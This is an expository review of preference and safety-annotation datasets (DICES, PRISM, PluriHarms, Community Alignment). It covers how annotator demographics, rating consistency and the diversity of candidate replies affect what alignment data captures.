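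*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a real conversation in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Of 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black annotators and 36% of the white ones. An all-white pool would probably not have labelled it unsafe. Each percentage comes from about 25 people and has a standard error of about 10 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so it is not typical.

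Nearly complete agreement is rare once enough people rate an item. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators were unanimous on 0.5% of the comments in a dataset of online comments with about 32 ratings each on a five-point scale. Smaller panels can still preserve some information about disagreement if the builders keep the individual votes. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers label each of 6,731 Arabic comments for sexism. A majority label treats a two-to-one vote like a unanimous one, but models made more errors on the divided comments. Models trained on vote shares instead of majority labels matched the annotators more closely on divided comments but did somewhat worse on unanimous ones.

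Some disagreement in DICES is error. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that some annotators had rated the whole conversation instead of the last reply. If the user says something vile and the chatbot declines politely, those annotators would answer "unsafe" for a reason unrelated to their values.

Google's safety experts also disagreed with the majority of annotators on 34% of the conversations in DICES-350. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have applied its policies more strictly. A majority vote can also hide a large minority who agreed with the expert.

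### Differences by gender, ethnicity, age and country

Homan and colleagues analysed 101,286 ratings by 252 people from both subsets. Their statistical model estimates how ratings differ by group, while accounting for how strict each annotator is and how risky each conversation is. The table shows their estimates without interactions between traits. A figure above 1 means the group rated more replies unsafe, and an interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no difference.

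| Group | Reported odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| Black, compared with white | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| Latino, compared with white | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 |
| East Asian, compared with white | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| South Asian, compared with white | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| Indigenous, compared with white | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Trend from younger to older | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

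Because the paper describes a probit model, true odds ratios would be further from 1 than the figures given. The figures are best read as showing the direction and rough size of the differences. The Indigenous group had only ten people.

The finding that younger people are stricter is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because two papers disagree on how many young people rated DICES-350. The dataset's own paper reports 49 people in the youngest group, while a later paper's table adds up to 34 for the same 104 annotators. Someone should resolve this discrepancy before a developer relies on the finding.

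Race and gender also interact. For East Asian women, the model multiplies the separate estimates for East Asian people and for women by 0.47 (interval 0.23 to 0.93), making them less likely to object than those two estimates alone would suggest. For South Asian women the extra factor is 1.56, but its interval (0.87 to 2.83) includes 1, which would mean no interaction. Adding such interactions hardly improved the model's predictions overall.

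In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether members of a group in DICES-350 agree with one another more than with outsiders. They divided agreement within the group by agreement with everyone else, after correcting both for chance. A result of 1 means that the group has no shared perspective of its own.

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
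| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latino women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

To test these ratios, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among annotators and counted how often the shuffled data produced a ratio as extreme. All five ratios were significant at the usual 5% level, but only the ratio for white men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, against about two to one in the whole pool. Neither gender nor age alone produced a significant ratio.

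The result for Asian women may come from grouping South Asian and East Asian women together. Homan and colleagues found that the two groups' ratings lean in opposite directions, so a combined group would agree poorly even if the pool had the right number of Asian annotators. Combining narrow groups can also hide agreement, as it did for white men and women. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a successor dataset of generated images, whose annotators were therefore recruited by combinations of age, gender and ethnicity.

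*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) is the main source on differences between countries. In DICES-990, knowing whether annotators were in India or the United States reduced the unexplained variance between them by 7.6%, compared with 7.4% for knowing their age, gender and ethnicity. Country still improved the statistical model after the researchers accounted for those traits (p = 0.005), as did cultural region in five of the seven other datasets they tested. However, the Indian annotators in this analysis all belonged to one ethnic category, so DICES-990 is poorly suited to separating the effect of country from that of ethnicity.

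### How much demographics predict

A reduction of about 7% is small, and it applies only to the variance between annotators, not to all the variance in ratings. Critics of demographic recruitment can cite several newer studies with similar results. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes the demographic signal in DICES as weak. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when interactions were included.

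*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed a hate speech dataset and an offensive language dataset, using hundreds of features of the text alongside the annotators' traits. No annotator trait had a clear effect by itself in either dataset. Of the 22 effects that remained, 16 were for features of the wording, such as the number of slurs. Annotators' attitudes also had a strong effect, and some traits mattered only in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. On this evidence, a developer who wants a range of judgements might do better to ask annotators about their attitudes than to count their demographic groups.

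Their statistical method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so a trait that showed no clear effect may still have a modest one. The patterns also differed between datasets, and neither dataset contained chatbot conversations. But the objection is right that someone's age, gender and ethnicity poorly predict how that person will rate a particular reply.

Annotators' demographics can be weak predictors of labels on average and still strongly affect the labels on contested items. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in sexism labels to differences between tweets. In the same data, Black annotators' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of white annotators. If that ratio applied to every tweet, 5% of Black annotators would call a tweet sexist when 1% of white annotators did, and nearly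 all would when 99% of white annotators did, so the majority label would be the same in both groups. But if 20% of white annotators called a tweet sexist, 58% of Black annotators would, and the majority label would differ between the groups.

Averages hide this because they include replies that don't divide the groups. Suppose one reply in ten divides groups A and B, and 36% of each group object to each of the other nine. Group membership then accounts for about 2% of the disagreement on the ten replies. A model that assumes the same gap between the groups on every reply explains only about 0.2%.

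Saakyan and colleagues looked for such items in DICES-990. For each conversation they estimated the probability H that most people in a country's group would call it unsafe, then calculated

S = H_India × (1 − H_US),

and the same with the countries exchanged. If H is 0.9 for India and 0.2 for the United States, S is 0.72. They counted a conversation as culturally sensitive if either score exceeded 0.5. This identified 130 of the 990 conversations (13.1%), of which 107 were unsafe only to the Indian group and 23 only to the American one. A pool recruited entirely in the United States would probably have labelled most of those 107 safe. A score just above 0.5 is little better than a coin flip, though, and with a threshold of 0.7 the rate across the datasets they examined falls to about 3%.

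Variance explained depends on a group's size as well as on the share of its members who object. If group A made up 2% of the pool instead of 20%, and 80% of its members still objected, it would account for about 3% of the disagreement over the reply instead of 21%. Using variance explained to decide whose objections matter would therefore unfairly favour large groups. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that builders should preserve disagreement as a value in itself, whether or not it improves a model.

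That argument supports recording minority views, but it does not show that ethnicity or gender is the best way to find them. Most of the disagreement in DICES is within groups, so treating the majority view of 23 Black annotators as "the Black view" would again hide minority views, this time within the group. Demographic recruitment is better seen as a way to reduce the risk of leaving people out. Asking annotators about their attitudes could then show which differences matter for a particular kind of reply.

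### What stayed unbalanced

Asian annotators made up a fifth of the DICES-350 pool, far above their share of the US population, so its unweighted percentages are not national estimates. DICES-990 covers only the US and India, and its conversations are in English, which most people in India do not speak.

The conversations come from an even narrower source, since they all involve one chatbot and people trying to make it misbehave. In DICES-350, nearly 22% of conversations concerned race, 14% politics and 10% gender. The researchers also chose half of the DICES-350 conversations from those already labelled unsafe. The shares of unsafe ratings and contested conversations therefore do not indicate how common either would be in ordinary use. A safety rating also does not show which reply a person would prefer.

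Aroyo and colleagues balanced the pool of annotators, but DICES does not record who wrote the conversations. Annotators in India could object only to replies on subjects those writers had raised.

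## PRISM: preferences from 75 countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* from 1,500 people in November and December 2023. Each participant chose what to talk about, whereas DICES annotators could judge only conversations that other people had written. PRISM participants also rated the replies and filled in a survey, which the researchers linked to every rating.

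### Six conversations each

Participants came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take part in research. They earned £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. In the survey, they gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country, and described their values in a few sentences. They also wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave and rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity.

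Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to the conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked each for two conversations on any subject, two about something important to them or their values, and two about something people in their community or country would disagree on. The prompts are therefore a sample stratified by conversation type. The dataset has thousands of conversations on contested subjects, whereas InstructGPT's reward model had perhaps a few hundred moral questions to learn from. Because participants were asked to raise such subjects, the data don't measure how often people raise them on their own.

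Up to four models, picked at random from 21, answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies. Most participants contributed about the same amount, so a few prolific people do not dominate PRISM the way a few dominated Anthropic's red-team data.

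A score contains more information than a choice. Scores of 90 and 20 express a stronger preference than scores of 55 and 50, though both pairs reduce to the same comparison. But people use sliders differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

### What the survey adds

Linking the survey to the ratings lets researchers reweight the sample, as pollsters do. About 7% of PRISM's participants were 65 or older. To represent a population where 20% are that old, researchers can give each rating from this group a weight of 20/7, or about 2.9. Chatbot Arena's operators cannot reweight their ratings this way. Researchers can also compare reward models trained on different groups' ratings, adapt a model to one person's profile, or check whether a surprising result comes from a handful of people.

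The survey also lets researchers compare what people say they want with what they choose. On average, participants scored the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing a reply. Participants may have found it hard to state preferences in the abstract, or a quality such as safety may never have come up in their conversations. Either way, a developer who asked these people for principles might build a different model from one who used their ratings.

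### Where the participants lived

The 75 countries are participants' countries of birth, and the figure seems to be one too high. The paper's table lists 74 countries and territories, plus three people who preferred not to say. Twenty-three of the 74 have one participant each. The effective number of countries, calculated with the same formula as the effective number of contributors, is about 9.6.

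| Place of birth | People | Largest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | |
| Rest of Europe | 313 | Spain (19) |
| United Kingdom | 292 | |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico (69), Chile (63) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | Australia (65), New Zealand (64) |
| Africa | 118 | South Africa (91) |
| Asia | 60 | India, Japan and South Korea (9 each) |
| Middle East | 50 | Israel (47) |
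| Canada | 50 | |

The sample is even narrower by country of residence. Participants reported living in 37 countries, but none lived in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, six of the world's seven most populous countries. At most 18 of the 60 people born in Asia still lived there.

The sampling frame explains most of the imbalance in PRISM's sample. Kirk and colleagues recruited people who were fluent in English and whose Prolific profiles showed that they lived in the country where they were born. Every Prolific member in Africa who met those conditions lived in South Africa. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who go online only by phone. About 99% of the text is in English. Just over half of participants were non-religious, and the sample includes 31 Muslims and five Hindus.

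For the United States and the United Kingdom, Prolific supplied samples matched to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues recruited 386 people in the US and 341 in the UK (one appendix swaps the two numbers). The US sample still had too many white and middle-aged people, so the researchers also selected smaller, better-balanced sets of 230 people in the US and 243 in the UK. Even in these sets, some groups' shares were off by up to about 7 percentage points. Weighting could not fill every gap, because the sample had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. The matching also did not cover education, income or politics.

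These two samples come closer to representing a national public than any other data discussed so far. Their participants still lack what Coyne calls authority, because no developer agreed to follow their judgements. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not give participants power to change any deployed model.

### Topics by group

An algorithm sorted about 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. Topics depended strongly on the type of conversation. Controversial conversations were more often about abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict, and open ones about recipes, travel or popular culture. The date also affected the topics, as the researchers collected the data within weeks of the Hamas attack of October 2023 and just before Christmas.

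Kirk and colleagues tested 638 links between a demographic group and a topic, controlling for conversation type, and found 73 significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce about six. Women and non-binary people raised gender more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But demographics and conversation type together explained only about 3% of the variation in whether a prompt concerned a given topic. Recruiting a wider range of people therefore changes the mix of prompts somewhat, but most of the variety comes from differences between individuals.

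### Rankings that depend on who is sampled

To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues used a method related to Google's PageRank. In this method, a hypothetical community uses one model at a time. At each step, a randomly chosen rival replaces the current model with a probability equal to the rival's share of wins against it. A model's score is the share of time the community spends using it over an indefinite number of steps. If there were only two models, one that won 60% of their contests would score 60%.

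The models' ranking depended on which participants were included. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, while Llama-2-7B fell seven places among those from Asia and Google's PaLM 2 fell four among those from the United States. The ranking also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial topics but poorly in open conversations, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

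Much of the variation in the regional results may be due to chance. A random sample of 100 participants yields only about 14 contests for each pair of models, and Kirk and colleagues found that the top ten models could barely be distinguished with samples of that size. Africa had at most 118 participants and Asia at most 60. The reported changes in rank are also the largest among 21 models, and some model would probably have moved several places even if every region had the same preferences.

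A further experiment gives better evidence because it tests sampling directly. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of 10 to 100 people from the US and UK samples, found each panel's favourite model, and measured how well that model suited various groups. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited people less well. In the US, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose models that suited the whole sample slightly better but suited people who were not white less well. The average for a mostly white population can therefore improve even when the choice is worse for a minority.

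No panel could have satisfied everyone. When the most popular model in the US sample was among the four on offer, people rated it highest 45% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected from a random choice but still less than half.

### Prompts and tastes are entangled

Because participants wrote their own prompts, a difference in ratings between groups may reflect what they asked about. Suppose everyone would give a model 80 for recipes and 40 for questions about abortion. The model would average 72 in a group that asks about abortion in 20% of its conversations and recipes in the rest, and 78 in a group that asks about abortion in only 5%, even though both groups have the same preferences.

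Separating the two requires several people to rate the same reply to the same prompt, as in DICES. In PRISM, this happened by accident for only 40 combinations of prompt and reply, 26 of which had just two raters. The highest and lowest scores for each combination differed by an average of 35.4 points. When the same person received identical replies to one opening prompt, their scores differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8, so imprecise use of the slider cannot explain most of the disagreement between people.

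PRISM also ranks models differently from Chatbot Arena, with GPT models doing worse and some open models doing better. The different participants may be one reason, but the topics also differed, and Kirk and colleagues had told the models to answer in about 50 words. Developers had already tuned the models to particular norms, which limits what anyone can learn about participants' values from their choices among the replies.

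Many of the 40 shared prompts were greetings. Eight people who typed "hello" received the same one-line offer of help and gave it scores ranging from 21 to 100. Differences in values are unlikely to explain such a wide range for a reply to a greeting.

### Whether a rating expresses a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should ask whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people with no opinion on a political question answered it anyway, and gave almost random answers when asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a range from these "non-attitudes", which carry no information about values, to genuine preferences.

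| Response | What lies behind it | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no preference; the person answers because someone asked | repeat the item later | exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | a judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | reword the item without changing its meaning | improve the question and interpret with caution |
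| Measurement artifact | a misreading or a fault in the task | reverse the order of replies; ask how people understood the question | repair the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | a view that holds across occasions and wordings | the answer stays stable | train on it and preserve disagreement |

Repeating items to check raters' consistency does not reveal whether they interpret a question the same way. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "kind", both will be consistent, but their ratings will differ because they are answering different questions.

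### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to PRISM and to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They counted a person as inconsistent when they scored two near-identical items at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) differed by this much. They examined 44 of these pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

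The PRISM evidence of inconsistent ratings is weaker than it looks. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the 44 cases as ratings from separate occasions, but several of the prompts they print clearly come from the middle of a conversation, such as one giving thanks for investment advice. At that stage, PRISM showed two replies from the same model together, so the participant probably saw both copies at once. Four of the eight printed examples also include a score of exactly 50, where the slider starts. Someone who saw the same reply twice may have rated one copy and left the other slider alone. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but those checks would not catch this.

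They also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to be based on about 44,000 pairs, or 31 per person, far more than could come from repeated questions. Most of the pairs are probably different replies to the same prompt, and scoring those differently is the purpose of the task.

PluriHarms is a better test of how wording affects ratings. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. The average rating also fell by 15 points between the two versions, so annotators may have noticed a difference that the researchers did not. Gaps this large are still a good reason to check ratings before training on them.

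### What filtering changed

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The figure comes only from PluriHarms and uses a different measure of inconsistency. For annotator a and theme t, such as privacy or self-harm, the inconsistency ratio is

(variance of a's ratings within t) / (expected variance of a random set of a's ratings of the same size).

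Ghafouri and colleagues divide the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets, and take a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. For example, variances of 450 and 900 give a ratio of 0.5. They split the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew panels of five, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or about 11%. Panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. They do not explain how these counts yield 18.6%. Only the two counts together, 28 of 150, come close, and that total includes verdicts that changed when the researchers kept the less consistent annotators instead.

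The filter cuts at the median, so it removes half of the annotators, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as removing only the most inconsistent ones. They do not compare it with removing a random half, so some of the 17 changes may be due to chance. The 13-point shift they report in average ratings is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

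The ratio may also penalise careful annotators. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about weapons, ranging from the history of the crossbow to instructions for a bomb. An annotator who rates all five near 90 looks consistent because their ratings vary little within the theme. Another who rates the crossbow prompt 5 and the bomb prompt 95 looks inconsistent, even though only this annotator distinguished between the prompts.

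### Whom a consistency filter removes

In PluriHarms, more consistent annotators rated content as more harmful, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all annotators equally gives too much weight to unstable, permissive judgements. But if the ratio partly measures willingness to call some prompts in a theme harmless, the filter removes people for holding a more permissive view. A model trained on the remaining ratings would refuse more, and its developers might believe they had only removed noise.

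Demographic groups could lose influence too. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' traits hardly predict inconsistency, and concluded that it is not confined to particular groups. But the analysis covers only 97 people, and small differences matter when the cut removes half of them. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than other annotators', with a standard error of 0.024, so the difference may be due to chance. It is about half the standard deviation between annotators. If it is real, a cut at the median would remove roughly 60% of the women and 40% of the men from a pool with equal numbers of each.

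Language may also be a source of bias. About 41% of PRISM's participants were not native English speakers, and a test that rewords technical prompts might mark some of them as inconsistent because they misunderstood one version. Filtering out their ratings would make the sample less international, whereas better wording would help them express their views.

Repeating items is a safer check than the ratio because it does not penalise annotators for distinguishing between prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting ratings based on this check would improve a reward model. Before removing anyone, a builder with survey data like PRISM's can compare the backgrounds of the people who would be removed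 and those who would remain, and how each group rates clear cases.

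## Community Alignment: when the replies on offer are alike

PRISM's participants came from dozens of countries, but they could choose only among replies written by 21 models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this limits what a preference dataset can contain, however well its builders recruit participants. The paper, from Meta, introduces Community Alignment, a dataset for which the researchers changed how a model writes the candidate replies.

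The paper's example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", while others would prefer a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If the model offers four versions of the secular reply, a religious annotator has to pick one, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort. Recruiting more religious annotators would only add records of the same kind.

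### What a choice between similar replies can teach

The loss function used to train reward models shows why. Suppose a reward model scores replies as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w·s(y),

where s(y) is 1 if the reply appeals to faith and 0 if it does not, q covers everything else, and w is the weight that the model gives to such appeals. Let d be the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's score. The slope of the loss with respect to w, for one comparison, is

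∂loss/∂w = −(1 − σ(d)) · ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ).

If both replies are secular, the last bracket is zero, so the comparison leaves w unchanged no matter who made the choice. The reward model would learn nothing about faith from even a million such comparisons, though it would learn a great deal about length and tone.

Candidate replies are therefore also a sample, drawn from what the chosen model is likely to write. Zhang and colleagues point out that pollsters have long known that the answer options on a questionnaire affect the result, but builders of preference datasets have mostly overlooked this.

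### A survey of 15,000 people

To find out how much people's preferences vary, Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

- **Traditional or secular-rational:** Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put more weight on reason and individual autonomy, and accept social change more readily.
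- **Survival or self-expression:** Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values favour tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and the American one also by race. Each respondent saw 20 of 60 prompts in their own language. In India, half chose Hindi and half English. The prompts were everyday requests, such as help with a headline or a present for a niece.

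Each prompt came with four short replies written by Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B. One was the model's default reply. The researchers chose the other three from replies the model had written to express different values, usually one for each end of a dimension and one balanced reply. For the request "Help me talk to my mom", the traditional reply says that a mother "deserves your obedience and gratitude", and the secular-rational one treats the conversation as a problem to analyse. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

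Zhang and colleagues scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In every country the scores clustered around the middle, with many people towards each of the four corners. The five countries looked much alike, although Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries clearly in the original survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts were about everyday matters, while the original questions concern subjects such as God and abortion.

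The main scores exclude choices of Llama's default reply. People chose that reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave people two options on that side. Including them shifts the scores towards self-expression, though many people still lean towards survival values.

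If the two dimensions were equally common, an American saw about seven prompts on each, and about three choices on each would remain after the exclusion. An average of so few choices is very noisy. People with no lasting preference, choosing at random among the three remaining replies, would also spread out towards all four corners. The survey is therefore weaker evidence of stable disagreement than its size suggests.

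Some of the labels are also doubtful. In the "survival" version of a story about talking trees, the trees save water in a drought. The "survival" toast to a groom whom the speaker used to date is a joke about being relieved not to marry him. In the published list, the question "What capabilities do you have?" has two secular-rational replies and no traditional one, so respondents faced the same gap that the study describes.

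### The replies of 21 models

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models from several companies and let them answer freely. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply that people had seen and picked which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. When tested on the hand-labelled replies from the survey, the judge was right 80% to 84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88% to 91% on the survival dimension, depending on the language. A model had written those replies to differ from one another, so the judge may be less accurate on ordinary answers.

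In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many separate systems produce the same outcomes. The models also leaned this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

The paper's best-known figure is that the models' English replies align with only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate it, the researchers took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. Americans chose a model's default reply more often than the other three replies combined, so the figure does not mean that 59% of people dislike what models write.

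The 41% is also close to what chance would produce. If the lowest model score is 0.5 on both dimensions and each person's score is the average of three random choices, about 40% of people would score at least 0.5 on both. This is because 17 of the 27 possible sets of three choices (63%) average at least 0.5, and 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. We therefore can't tell from the 41% whether people chose at random.

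The models' replies alone provide better evidence for the monoculture. Zhang and colleagues drew four replies to each prompt, the most that annotators usually see, and measured coverage, which is how often at least one reply expressed a given value. Averaged across models, coverage was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase coverage. A higher temperature can change how a model words its advice without changing the advice.

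*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) also finds limited variety, using a different method. It compares models' open-ended answers with matched samples of human answers on three tasks, without fixing the categories in advance. The models' answers covered less of the human range, but clustered near its centre instead of in one corner. Where models' answers fall relative to people's may therefore depend on the task and on what researchers measure.

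### Negatively correlated sampling

In the usual method, a model answers the same prompt several times without access to its earlier answers. If π(y|x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x, the probability of a particular set of four is

π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) · π(y₃|x) · π(y₄|x).

A type of reply that a model rarely gives is equally rare in each draw. If a model gave a traditional reply 4% of the time, four draws would include at least one about 15% of the time, which matches the average coverage. Raising coverage to 60% would take 23 draws, more than any annotator could compare carefully. It would take even more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional reply.

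Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. A simple instruction is enough:

1. The developer gives the model the user's prompt and adds: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."
2. The model writes all four replies in one pass, with a marker at the start of each.
3. Because the earlier replies are already in its text, the model can make the next one different.
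4. The developer splits the text at the markers and shows the four replies to an annotator.

With c for the added instruction, the probability of the set becomes

π(y₁|x, c) · π(y₂|x, c, y₁) · π(y₃|x, c, y₁, y₂) · π(y₄|x, c, y₁, y₂, y₃).

Average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither. The models could evidently write such replies but seldom did by default. When GPT-4o answered the test prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four separate times, every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one suggested starting with just five minutes of the task, and another said that life is not all about productivity.

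Even with the new method, about two sets in five contain no traditional reply, and nearly half contain no survival reply.

### Training on three sets of replies

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the candidate replies affect what a model can learn by keeping PRISM's opening prompts and varying only the replies. One dataset had four independent replies from Llama-3.3-70B, another had PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and a third had four negatively correlated replies from Llama-3.3-70B. A version of the GPT-4o judge then chose the preferred reply in each set, simulating an annotator who always favoured one of the four values. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, this judge scored 85.8% on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival dimension.

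The researchers used each dataset to steer two Llama models by four methods: showing the model ten examples in its instructions, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization. They measured how often the judge found the steered model's replies closer to the chosen value than the original model's. A result of 50% means no change. The table gives the results for the smaller model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

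| Value the judge favoured | Independent replies, one model | PRISM's replies, 21 models | Negatively correlated replies, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

One model told to vary its replies was therefore more useful than 21 models answering independently. The new method gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, steering method and model. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values by example.

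Zhang and colleagues say that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from existing data, which is a slight overstatement. DPO on PRISM's replies moved the smaller model some way towards three of the four values. But the gains were small, even though the simulated annotator always chose according to a single value, and real annotators would supply a weaker signal.

The same judge chose the replies and scored the results. This is defensible here, because a method that fails to learn the judge's preferences from ordinary replies has failed whether or not the judge understands traditional values. The results are weaker evidence that people would prefer the steered models, since no person took part in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the new method's benefit only on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and that ideally it would extend to many other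 kinds of preference.

### The released dataset

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, a separate group from the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey. Meta hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform in two waves, in spring and autumn 2025, and paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. They lived in the same five countries as the survey respondents but were not nationally representative.

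Annotators held conversations of two to four turns and chose among four replies at each turn. At the first turn, Llama-3.3-70B had written three of the replies together and the fourth by default. At later turns, it wrote all four together. Annotators were told to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of the choice.

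Some opening prompts came from the annotators and others from a prepared list. Because of the list, many people judged the same replies, which rarely happened in PRISM. At least ten annotators judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts.

The median annotator completed 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons. The most active completed 249 conversations, which at four turns each would be 996 comparisons, or 0.4% of the dataset, so no single annotator dominates the data.

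Zhang and colleagues also identified a balanced subset for each country.

| Country | All annotators | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 775 |
| Brazil | 703 | 575 |
| United States | 672 | 350 |
| Italy | 531 | 290 |
| France | 505 | 225 |
| Total | 3,603 | 2,215 |

The subsets are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Most groups are within 5 percentage points of their targets, and people aged 55 or over in France and Italy are within 10. The age and gender targets are based on each country's users of generative AI, not all its adults. The ethnicity categories vary by country. They are immigrant and non-immigrant in France, and Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other in India, so the balancing does not control India's shares of Hindus and Muslims.

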